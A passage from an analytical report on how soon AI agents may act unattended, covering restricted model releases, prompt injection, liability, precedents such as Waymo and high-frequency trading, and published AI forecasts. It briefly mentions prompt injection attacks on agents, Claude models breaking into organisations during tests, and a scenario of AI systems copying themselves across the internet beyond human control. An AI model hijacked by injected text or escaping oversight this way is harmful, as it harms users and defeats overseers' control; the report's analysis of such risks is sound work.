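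Rodriguez describes Anthropic's equivalent threshold as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached this point. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks it has, based on her reading of METR's investigation and Anthropic's policy.

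In these disputes the company that would have to slow down also interprets the rule. The wording is vague enough to allow a generous interpretation, which either commercial pressure or an honest belief that the danger is manageable would encourage. It would be reasonable for a forecaster to add months to the time for security work once a company has held a product back, but not just because it has promised to pause.

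### Products held back

Several AI companies limited initial access to new models in 2026. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but at first gave it only to selected members of its Fairwind Program for cyber defenders. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google planned to use their feedback to strengthen the model's safeguards before offering it more widely. It also reports that Google was taking part in a voluntary scheme that gives the US government early access to powerful models. Other leading companies had imposed similar restrictions. Anthropic, for example, first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software.

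According to Diario TI's *Google reserva el primer acceso a Gemini 4 Argon*, only some of Fairwind's more than 650 partners received Argon. Those partners had to use phishing-resistant logins, control which employees could use the model and keep records of its use, and they could not share or resell access.

Google gave up some sales by doing this, which suggests that companies do not always release as early as they can. But Neon, which replaced Argon, was available to the public only seven weeks after Argon's announcement. If Fairwind's members could do useful security work throughout those seven weeks, the six-month delay in the worked example would shrink to about four and a half months. Fairwind's members may have kept part of their advantage for longer, since Google reserved a special version of Neon for trusted defenders.

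A company can also release models quickly and secure them well. Google was releasing a model every two weeks or so. Mowshowitz, reviewing its safety report on Argon, described the model as world class at resisting prompt injection, the attack that matters most to shopping agents, though he often could not tell what the report's scores meant. This counts against the race model's assumption that every precaution slows development.

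### Can AI help defenders more than attackers?

Restricted releases are based on the idea that a strong model helps defenders most if they get it first. Google says that early testers of Argon found a critical flaw that earlier leading models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google also offers CodeMender, an agent that looks for flaws and automates repairs.

An old calculation by Anderson shows what such help might achieve. He supposes that a large program has a million flaws, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, but the attacker's flaw has only a 1% chance of being among them. (Anderson says the defender finds 100,000 flaws and has a 10% chance, but that would take ten times as many hours.) An attacker with very few resources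 can therefore nearly always get in.

Now suppose AI multiplies the hours of testing. The table assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds and adds no new ones.

| Hours of testing in a year | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws among them that the defender missed |
|---|---|---|
| As in Anderson's example | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100 times as many for both | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times as many for both | 1,000 | 0.05 |
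| 100 times as many for the defender only | 1 | 0.37 |

If the attacker and defender get the same help, security gets much worse before it improves. The attacker has 37 usable flaws instead of one, until testing takes so little effort that the defender finds almost all of them. If only the defender gets the help, the attacker is worse off from the start. This is a good argument for giving defenders a head start, even of a few weeks.

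Programmers can find and repair flaws in ordinary software, such as a website, one at a time. Prompt injection can't be fixed this way because an attacker can always reword the injected instruction. More testing can make a model harder to fool, but it can't cover every possible wording.

Anderson's calculation also supports the view that companies find weaknesses by releasing products. Different testers find different flaws, so a laboratory with a few dozen testers will miss many that a million users would encounter. With Anthropic's auto mode, for example, an outside researcher soon found an attack that the hired testers had missed. Anthropic might still have missed it after another six months of testing with the same methods.

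A company learns from a release only if somebody notices the failure and can repair it before it does much harm. Most of the organisations that Claude models broke into in 2026 had not noticed. A limited release, in which a few hundred customers use an agent with small spending limits and keep full records, would reveal many of the same weaknesses with less harm. It would also allow more time for security work, whereas a general release uses that time up.

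### Buyers, liability and insurance

Customers could slow the spread of insecure agents by refusing to buy them, but the company surveys suggest that many companies deploy agents they don't fully trust. Anderson observes that managers often buy from well-known suppliers even when they know the product is poor, because they won't be fired for choosing a big name. A manager who worries about agents may still buy one from the company everybody else uses.

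The businesses that agents buy from have a more direct way to insist on security. A shop that loses money to badly behaved agents can block them, as Amazon has done, even if the agents' owners are satisfied. Shops may also block agents to protect their own sales, so a block doesn't prove that an agent is dangerous. The risk of being blocked still gives an agent's maker a commercial reason to satisfy shops, even though they are not its customers.

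Liability would probably do more, since the cash-machine comparison suggests that companies protect a system better when they pay for its failures. If the maker of a shopping agent had to refund every purchase that resulted from prompt injection, it would have a much stronger reason to limit what the agent can spend than if the workshop owner bore the loss.

Insurance can have a similar effect, because an insurer that pays for accidents wants to know which products cause them. Anderson mentions laboratories that the insurance industry runs to test equipment for its member companies. An insurer that covered businesses against mistakes by their agents could charge less if the agents had passed such a test, which would give careful makers something to advertise. The insurer would need records of how often agents cause losses to set its prices, and hardly anyone collects these yet.

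These forces may act too slowly to affect the first years of routine use. In TechRadar's *Security and your mother's Linux box*, Anderson says that the car industry took two generations, and needed litigation, to fix the problem of makers not paying for failure. Courts might move faster for AI agents, but a lawsuit normally begins after someone has suffered a loss. In the worked example, the interval from first trials to routine use is only 12 months.

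### How much of the haste is due to competition?

Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI shortened its tests to keep up with competitors. This is the most direct evidence of motive because the sources were involved in the process, although they saw only part of the company. Release schedules and disputed thresholds are weaker evidence. They are consistent with commercial pressure, but could also result from faster development, a shortage of evaluators or confidence in automated tests.

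Nobody can observe how long the same companies would test their models without competitors. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months in a less crowded market, but comparing that with o3 doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because by 2025 OpenAI also had better tools and more experience. Competition reduced defenders' time on o3 by nearly six months if it explains the whole difference, and not at all if automation does. The actual reduction is probably in between, since OpenAI said its tests had become more efficient, while its testers said the tests had also become less thorough.

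Companies could narrow this range by publishing how many days outside testers had with each finished model. Researchers could then compare those figures with rivals' launch dates. If competition is the main cause, testing times should shrink in the weeks after a rival releases a stronger model and recover when the company is well ahead. If automation is the main cause, testing times should fall steadily whatever rivals do.

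## What earlier autonomous technologies suggest

Self-driving cars, automated trading and electric motors all worked in demonstrations years before they were in ordinary use. Each delay had a different cause. The causes matter more to a forecast than the length of the delays, because some of these causes hardly apply to AI agents.

### Self-driving cars

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for a driverless car that could cross a desert course, and no entrant got further than about seven miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town, where the cars had to deal with each other and human drivers, and six finished. Google began its own project in 2009 and renamed it Waymo in 2016, according to *Dmitri Dolgov*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview with Waymo's technology chief.

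Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020, 13 years after the mock town. San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain this delay in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. As a self-driving car improves, it can drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving it further. AlphaZero, a chess program, went through a similar loop in hours by playing against itself. Cars needed two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round.

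Waymo's robotaxi service grew quickly once it worked. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*) and about 400,000 in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). Weekly rides doubled three times in those 21 months, or once every seven months. At that rate, Waymo would have reached its target of a million rides a week in November 2026.

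In California, Waymo's largest state, weekly rides rose 8%, from about 330,000 in April to 357,000 in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). They would have risen 64% if they had doubled every seven months. Growth had already begun to slow in the first quarter, before Waymo had trouble on freeways.

Waymo started carrying passengers on California freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It stopped in May 2026 because its cars kept driving into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeway rides resumed at the end of July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles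 that were slowing traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

The three cars in one construction zone are a bad sign for agents. Three human drivers would probably not all have made that mistake, but cars running the same software may well all make it. Similarly, if a popular shopping agent misreads a timber merchant's order form, it will make the same error for every workshop that uses it.

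Waymo's cars also still get help from remote staff, who assisted them 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides. An agent company could similarly have staff step in when an order goes wrong. The workshop owner would then approve nothing, but staffing costs would grow with the number of orders.

After 19 years, driverless rides are still a tiny part of the market. Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026. Uber provides that many in about half an hour, based on figures in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. The service is ordinary for some people in San Francisco but unavailable to most Americans, so whether it counts as routine depends on which population the forecaster considers.

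### A bet on a sixteenth birthday

The journalist Timothy Lee and the economics writer Ryan Avent had to settle that kind of question in advance. In 2010 Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because self-driving cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. In *A Bet*, Lee (2010) wagered $500 against it. Avent would win if, on her birthday, a person with no licence could get into a car in Washington, give an address in Philadelphia, fall asleep and wake up there. The car had to be commercially available, and nobody could help guide it, either from inside the car or remotely.

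Lee was doubtful because prototypes still relied on a person to handle tricky situations, and because the path from a prototype to a product that careless customers can use is almost always longer than people expect. He also expected carmakers to face huge lawsuits after crashes, and regulators to be even more timid than carmakers. He thought 16 years might be enough to overcome either the technical or the legal obstacles, but that the legal argument would hardly begin until the cars were safe.

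Lee won the bet when it came due in March 2026. He had been right for the wrong reasons, according to the notes to a conversation with Avent on Lee and Ball's podcast *AI Summer*. Regulation had slowed Waymo less than logistics and the many "edge cases", situations that a car seldom meets in testing. Lee had also guessed in 2010 that China or Singapore would go first, because their governments could ignore a public backlash. In the third quarter of 2026, the robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) worldwide, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, while Waymo's drove 33 million miles in California alone.

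The November ban does not support Lee's original argument about regulators, because California had approved a large expansion of Waymo's service in August and intervened after the cars repeatedly failed at the same task. Someone who kept updating their forecast but thought regulators were the main obstacle would have wrongly expected rapid growth as soon as California issued permits.

The outcome of the bet depended as much on its wording as on the technology. If it had been about crossing San Francisco, Avent could have won, provided the judge ignored the remote staff. The trip to Philadelphia required freeways and a service that connected two distant cities. Waymo took passengers on city streets years before it took them on freeways, although one of Lee's readers had guessed in 2010 that cars would drive themselves on highways first because highways are simpler. A likely reason is that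 errors at high speed are much more dangerous. If so, the severity of an error can determine the order of adoption, even when the more dangerous task is easier.

The history of any one technology is also only one of many ways it could have gone. *Self driving car bets*, a forecaster's review of similar wagers, argues that better technology would have sped up deployment significantly and that the pandemic seems to have set ride hailing back badly, so it recommends wide error bars. It also disputes the common story of wild overoptimism, since most experts the writer knew of had thought the cars were unlikely to be ready by 2023.

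Some companies planned for much faster growth. Lee (2025) notes in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* that Fiat Chrysler announced in 2018 that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans. The June 2026 recall covered about 6% of that number. In January 2025, Lee thought the mood in AI resembled that of the self-driving industry in 2018. Agents have since become far better at freelance projects, so the comparison no longer describes their abilities well. It may still hold for tasks where the rare failures are the dangerous ones.

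### Trading by software

Automated trading is the closest precedent for agents in an open environment. A trading program trades with strangers, many of which are also programs, and each side profits from the other's mistakes.

The New York Stock Exchange began routing orders electronically in 1976, but people on the trading floor handled much of the business for another three decades. Two changes favoured computers. In 2001 American exchanges switched from fractions of a dollar to cents, which reduced the profit on each trade and rewarded traders who could make many of them. Rules that took effect in 2007 protected a quoted price from being bypassed only if a computer could trade on it immediately. The research firm Tabb Group estimated that high-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, grew from about 20% of US share trading in 2005 to about 60% in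 2009.

The software took decades to become dominant and then tripled its share in four years. The share rose so quickly because the market had become easier for programs to use, which a forecaster who watched only the quality of the programs would have missed. Equivalent changes for agents include Walmart's gateway and the cryptographic signatures that OpenAI recommends to merchants.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down roughly 9% on the day at its lowest point. The SEC and the CFTC, the federal agencies that investigated, traced the fall to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company set its program to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

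That rule would have been sensible if high volume had meant that people wanted to buy, but high-frequency programs were buying the contracts and quickly reselling them to each other. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency programs traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The Chicago exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. Some shares had meanwhile traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

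The selling program did what its owner had told it to do. The crash is a real case of the problem Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe, in which individually safe agents form an unsafe system. US prosecutors took until 2015 to charge a London trader with misleading other programs that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

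The market already had some protection. After the crash of 1987, exchanges had introduced "circuit breakers" that halt all share trading when the market falls far enough, but the fall in May 2010 was too small to trigger them. The controls that suited fast programs came afterwards:

- June 2010: exchanges began to pause trading in a single large company's shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes.
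- November 2010: the SEC required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, including against credit limits.
- April 2013: exchanges began to reject trades outside a moving price band.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the circuit breakers as a good example of how society can regulate new uses of automation. But by Tabb's estimates, high-frequency trading passed half of the market in about 2008, so the price bands came about five years late. The first of these controls came only about five weeks after the crash, which suggests that exchanges could have introduced it earlier but had lacked a strong reason to.

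Even then, the controls did not stop every accident. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software update made its system send a large number of unintended orders. The SEC's rule on checking orders was already in force, but the firm's checks were inadequate.

Stock markets also have safeguards that the web lacks. A broker is responsible for every order, and a few exchanges can halt trading for everyone and cancel trades afterward. They cancelled more than 20,000 after the 2010 flash crash. Nobody could halt all shopping by agents, or cancel 20,000 orders placed with hundreds of merchants.

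### Electric motors in factories

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's retelling of his study, factory owners found for nearly 40 years that electrification brought no substantial gain in efficiency.

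In a furniture workshop of the 1890s, one steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the saws and lathes. The owner had to place each machine where the shaft could reach it, and the whole shaft turned even if only one saw was in use. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed none of this. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, so that owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new single-storey building, different management and differently trained workers, and few owners would tear down a factory that still made money.

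A workshop today can give an AI agent the same order forms and supplier list that its human buyer uses, much as some factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the drive shaft. The larger gain might come from letting the agent watch stock levels and split orders among merchants every day, but the owner would have to reorganise purchasing first.

The 40 years in the electrification example, though, are easy to misread as a precedent for the date of routine use, because they measure how long motors took to make factories much more productive. A technology can be in ordinary use long before it raises productivity, and none of the three thresholds for routine use requires agents to raise anyone's output. The 5% in 1900 is better evidence, since it shows that use itself spread slowly.

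### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from cases like these by distinguishing three stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, when people and firms decide to use those products. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A better model therefore changes little until somebody builds a product on it and organisations rearrange their work around that product. This process took decades for electricity, computers and the internet.

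Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has two parts, and the first concerns safety. They compiled about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about people, such as who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because nobody can anticipate how a complex model will fail. For example, a hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. They predict that adoption will stay slow wherever errors have serious consequences.

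The second part is about habit and organisation, and applies even where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. There is a similar gap between the first threshold, which is based on the number of companies, and the second, which is based on the number of actions.

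Software agents could spread faster than earlier technologies because they don't require new factories or cars. A new version can reach every customer overnight, and programmers have adopted agents far faster than electricity spread. Even OpenAI's lawyers took up Codex within months. When Claude Code's default changed, users who had not chosen another setting immediately stopped having to approve each action.

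Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that people do not integrate a tool into their work as soon as they have access to it. That is true, but the argument is weaker when a change of default lets an agent act without asking permission, because a firm that has already built the agent into its work does not have to reorganise anything to allow this.

Overnight software updates help less than they appear to, because a company can distribute a fix in hours but may need months of real use to learn whether it works, particularly if the failure is rare. Waymo had taken corrective action on construction zones before it returned to freeways in July, but its cars still drove into a construction zone in November.

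*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's points about slow adoption and unreliable benchmarks, but argues that they use these points to understate AI's impact. Adoption can be slow on average but very fast in a few fields, and those fields may be the ones that matter for security. After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, Kapoor defended his and Narayanan's view on Lee's *AI Summer*. He compared the model's skill at finding software flaws to "fuzzing" tools, which feed programs unexpected input until they crash. Those tools also caused alarm decades ago, but ended up helping defenders more than attackers. The comparison applies to flaws that a programmer can repair, but not to prompt injection.

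### Which precedent fits which agent

Four features account for most of the differences between these histories. The table compares them with three uses of agents.

| | Cost of an error | New equipment | Who grants permission | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Injury or death | A specially equipped car | Regulators | Often not |
| Automated trading | Money, sometimes a great deal | Computers and fast connections | Exchanges and brokers, under regulators' rules | Exchanges can cancel some trades |
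| Factory motors | Lost production | Motors, often a new building | The factory owner | Yes, at a price |
| Agents that write code | Usually a failed test | None | The programmer or employer | Usually, before release |
| Agents that shop | The price of the order, or leaked data | None | The owner, the shop and the payment system | Sometimes, by refund |
| Agents that run company systems | A wrong payment, an outage or lost records | Links to old software | The company | Records with a backup, but not sent messages |

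Agents that write code have the most favourable entry in every column and were easier to adopt than any of the three precedents. Given these features, their rapid spread is unsurprising, and it is a poor guide to how quickly agents will be adopted for the other two uses.

Shopping agents most resemble automated trading. They need no new equipment, most of their errors lose money rather than endanger lives, and a spending limit caps the loss. Their main obstacle is getting permission to operate. If large shops and payment companies agree on how to admit agents, unattended purchases could spread within a few years, as high-frequency trading did once the market suited it. Agents would take longer to start routinely haggling with unknown merchants, because no exchange vouches for either side. The trading precedent also suggests that many controls will come after the first expensive failure.

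Company systems vary too much for one precedent to fit them all. An agent that corrects supplier addresses is similar to one that writes code, because the firm can restore the old records. A firm that uses an agent to close its monthly accounts faces the factory owner's problem, since its data sit in separate systems and its staff's routines assume that people do the work. An agent that manages live infrastructure for a hospital or a power grid is much closer to a self-driving car, so the 13 years self-driving cars took to go from demonstration to first public use may be the more relevant figure. Survey questions about whether companies let agents "run core workflows" combine all three cases in one answer.

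## Forecasts by experts, markets and scenario writers, and their record

Precedents alone can't establish when agents will become routine, because different uses of agents resemble different technologies. Forecasters also use recent data and their own judgment, and some publish predictions precise enough to check later. Most of these predictions are about what AI systems will be able to do, and hardly any are about whether people will let agents act alone among strangers.

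### How the forecasts are made

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's 339 members come from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. It published its results from spring 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

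Even a careful panel's results can be misreported. The institute asked its panel what share of members would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" thinks it almost impossible that most of the panel will. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

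On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people submit probabilities, and the site combines them and scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. A common scoring rule is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who gave 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Prediction markets express probabilities as prices. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 30 cents, traders are treating the event as about 30% likely.

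Metaculus doesn't seem to have a question about how widely businesses use unattended agents or how often they deal with strangers' agents. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticises platforms and markets for covering only a small sample of general-interest questions.

AI forecasters may be able to fill the gap. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points a year earlier. But according to Astral Codex Ten, bots did much worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. One such question is how many timber merchants would accept agents' orders if Visa set liability rules.

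Scenario writers tell detailed stories with dates. The best known is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. They wrote it one period at a time, using trends, comments from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. The project also builds mathematical models and revises its forecasts every few months, most recently in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

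Industry analysts usually publish short predictions without probabilities. Gartner, which advises companies on technology, is the most quoted on agents. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Individual researchers, including METR's Ajeya Cotra, also publish forecasts.

### Current forecasts that bear on agents

A play-money market, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, also covers the subject of the panel's working-hours forecast below. The payment-card prediction comes from the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

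| Source and date | What has to happen | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | A model achieves 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert 8 hours or more | Experts: 2030 | Superforecasters: 2028; public: 2037 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050 | Experts: 62% | Superforecasters: 70%; public: 35% |
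| Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 | The US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | Experts: 2030 | 25% by 2028, 75% by 2034 |
| LEAP, before November 2025 | A St. Louis Fed study, or a similar one, estimates the share of US work hours that generative AI assists in 2027 | Experts: 8% | Market: 52% chance of less than 10% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on method |
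| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | None given | 35% to 65% |
| Cotra, January 2026 | AI systems could survive and keep multiplying if every human died | More likely than not by early 2036 | 2.5% by the end of 2026 |
| State of AI Report, 2026 | Visa or Mastercard introduces a dispute rule that assigns liability for agents' purchases, by the 2027 report | Yes | None given |
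| Gartner, 2025 | Companies cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 | Yes | None given |

None of these forecasts measures any of the three thresholds for routine use. The forecast of work hours counts even ordinary chatbot use, such as a clerk asking a chatbot to tidy an email. The card rule is the most relevant to unattended purchases, because a workshop owner would delegate more readily if someone else bore the cost of a fraudulent order. State of AI Report also predicts that a US regulator or exchange will blame an abnormal share-price move on similar orders from many retail investors' agents, which would repeat part of the 2010 flash crash.

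The experts' median forecasts for time horizons are hard to reconcile. They expected the longest 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling about every seven months, but to reach eight hours only in 2030. That would require growth to slow to one doubling every two and a half to three years. METR has never measured a trend nearly that slow, though the two medians need not describe any one expert's view.

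The experts estimated that if the harmful event happens at all, it has a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying by the 62% chance that it happens at all gives about a 31% chance by 2035 and 16% by 2031. They most often expected it to result from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Such an event could delay unattended use for a long time, and these figures are a reasonable starting point for estimating its probability.

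### What *AI 2027* predicted about agents

Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagined that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants. A user could tell an agent to order a burrito, and it would ask for confirmation before paying, but few people would use these assistants. Agents would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice. Coding agents would be further ahead, working more like employees who take instructions over Slack or Teams and make substantial code changes on their own.

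The project judged most of this correct in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 and advertised with a demonstration of booking a trip, struggled to attract users, while Claude Code's usage grew more than tenfold in three months. The project conceded that people had not used coding agents especially heavily through Slack or Teams, and that the agents may have been slightly more reliable than it expected.

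The forecasters graded these loosely worded claims themselves. An outside check, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), was less favourable, though only about 13% of the scenario's timeline had passed by then. Still, Kokotajlo and his co-authors correctly predicted that autonomy would spread sooner in programming than in shopping.

For each numerical prediction, the project estimated how fast the quantity had moved compared with the scenario. OpenAI's valuation, for instance, reached $500 billion about six months after publication instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By August 2026, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%.

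The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The project itself estimated that AI had sped up AI research only 17% as much as predicted. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. Both points are fair. An average of such different quantities is a poor guide to any one of them, and none of them is a count of unattended agents.

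Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a follow-up to *AI 2027*, imagined about 100,000 AI systems copying themselves across the internet without human control by November 2026, most of them earning money. That forecast is now due. The intrusions that companies disclosed in 2026 happened in their own tests and came nowhere near that scale. The scenario assumed *AI 2027*'s pace, and at 75% of that pace, the 18 months to November 2026 would become 24, ending in May 2027. The date is therefore wrong, but replication on this scale could still happen later. It would be hard to confirm, because agents that hide from their hosts are hard to count.

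### The November 2026 revision

Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, all the forecasters said a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher in the table, would probably arrive in 2027.

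The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

They then estimated the milestone's date in several ways. Extending recent gains in "research taste", or judgment about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories that match the 1.7 speed-up, and a later median if those histories must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

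The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. It also relies partly on benchmarks, which Naam considers a poor guide to real work. Even if the forecast is right, a laboratory could run AI researchers on its own computers well before a workshop lets an agent pay a merchant. The revision is strong evidence that agents' abilities may improve very quickly in 2027, but much weaker evidence about what people will allow agents to do.

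### A precise forecast, revised within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was around 40. Unlike most predictions about AI, hers specified a measure, a deadline and a range.

Within weeks of making her forecast, Cotra (2026) considered it much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The margin of error was huge, but the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks of more than eight hours. Cotra now guessed that agents would reach a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, which was ten months away.

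Cotra's revision may have gone too far. Benjamin Todd indirectly estimates 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, which is above her January median but within her original range, and well short of 100 hours. Cotra had also foreseen that METR would need longer tasks, so even her exact criterion depends on a test that changed before the deadline.

She had also listed ten tasks, five that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and five with about a 20% chance. Two of them involve the outside world. The easier is organising a birthday party for about 20 people, including the invitations, replies and food. The harder is organising a wedding for 100 guests, which requires bargaining with caterers and photographers.

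In August she graded all ten in *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026). AI had solved the hardest problem at the year's International Mathematical Olympiad and had produced research fit for a top mathematics journal, in spirit if not to the letter. She called the birthday party unclear because every component seemed to exist, but she knew of no documented case. She judged the wedding "very clearly far" from done and attributed this to agents' poor reliability and judgment. An oak order is a much smaller task than a wedding, but it also depends on strangers who may not reply or may change their price.

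### Forecasting ability and deployment together

Cotra has proposed a target that depends on deployment as well as ability, which is the point at which AI systems and their machines could survive without people. They would have to maintain power stations, make chips and build more of themselves. The milestone would not have arrived if an AI had the skill to do all this but people still ran the power stations.

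Cotra considers this dependence an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work within about two years of its becoming possible, so anyone who disagrees has to explain what would hold these companies back. Routine use by ordinary businesses also requires agents to be both able and allowed to do the work, but an ordinary business such as a furniture workshop has much less reason to hurry than a chipmaker.

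A forecast that combines ability and use hides the reason for an error. If agents are not buying oak unattended by 2029, they may be unable to, or merchants may be blocking them. A forecaster can find out which by publishing two dates, one for when agents will be able to do the task and one for when people will use them for it, assuming they can.

### Can anyone check Gartner's predictions?

In 2025 Gartner predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include AI agents by the end of 2026. The deadline is near, but whether the prediction comes true depends on which applications are counted and how an agent is defined. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents offered anything new. If relabelled chatbots count as agents, the prediction could come true even if the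 software is no more autonomous than before.

A checkable version of the forecast might be that at least 80 of the 200 business applications with the most paying users let an agent change a record or send a message without a person's approval. Someone could test those products in a few weeks.

Gartner also predicts that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Checking this requires a count of projects, but the surveys of abandoned projects and rollbacks count companies. If 100 companies each run ten projects and cancel one, every company has cancelled a project but only 10% of projects have ended. Even if the prediction comes true, use may grow quickly. If companies start 1,000 projects and cancel 450, the remaining 550 may still be far more than they had before.

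### Are forecasters too slow on benchmarks and too fast on everyday use?

A common view is that forecasters underestimate how fast AI improves on tests and expect people to start using it sooner than they do. The table compares both kinds of prediction with their outcomes. SWE-bench Verified measures how well AI repairs real software.

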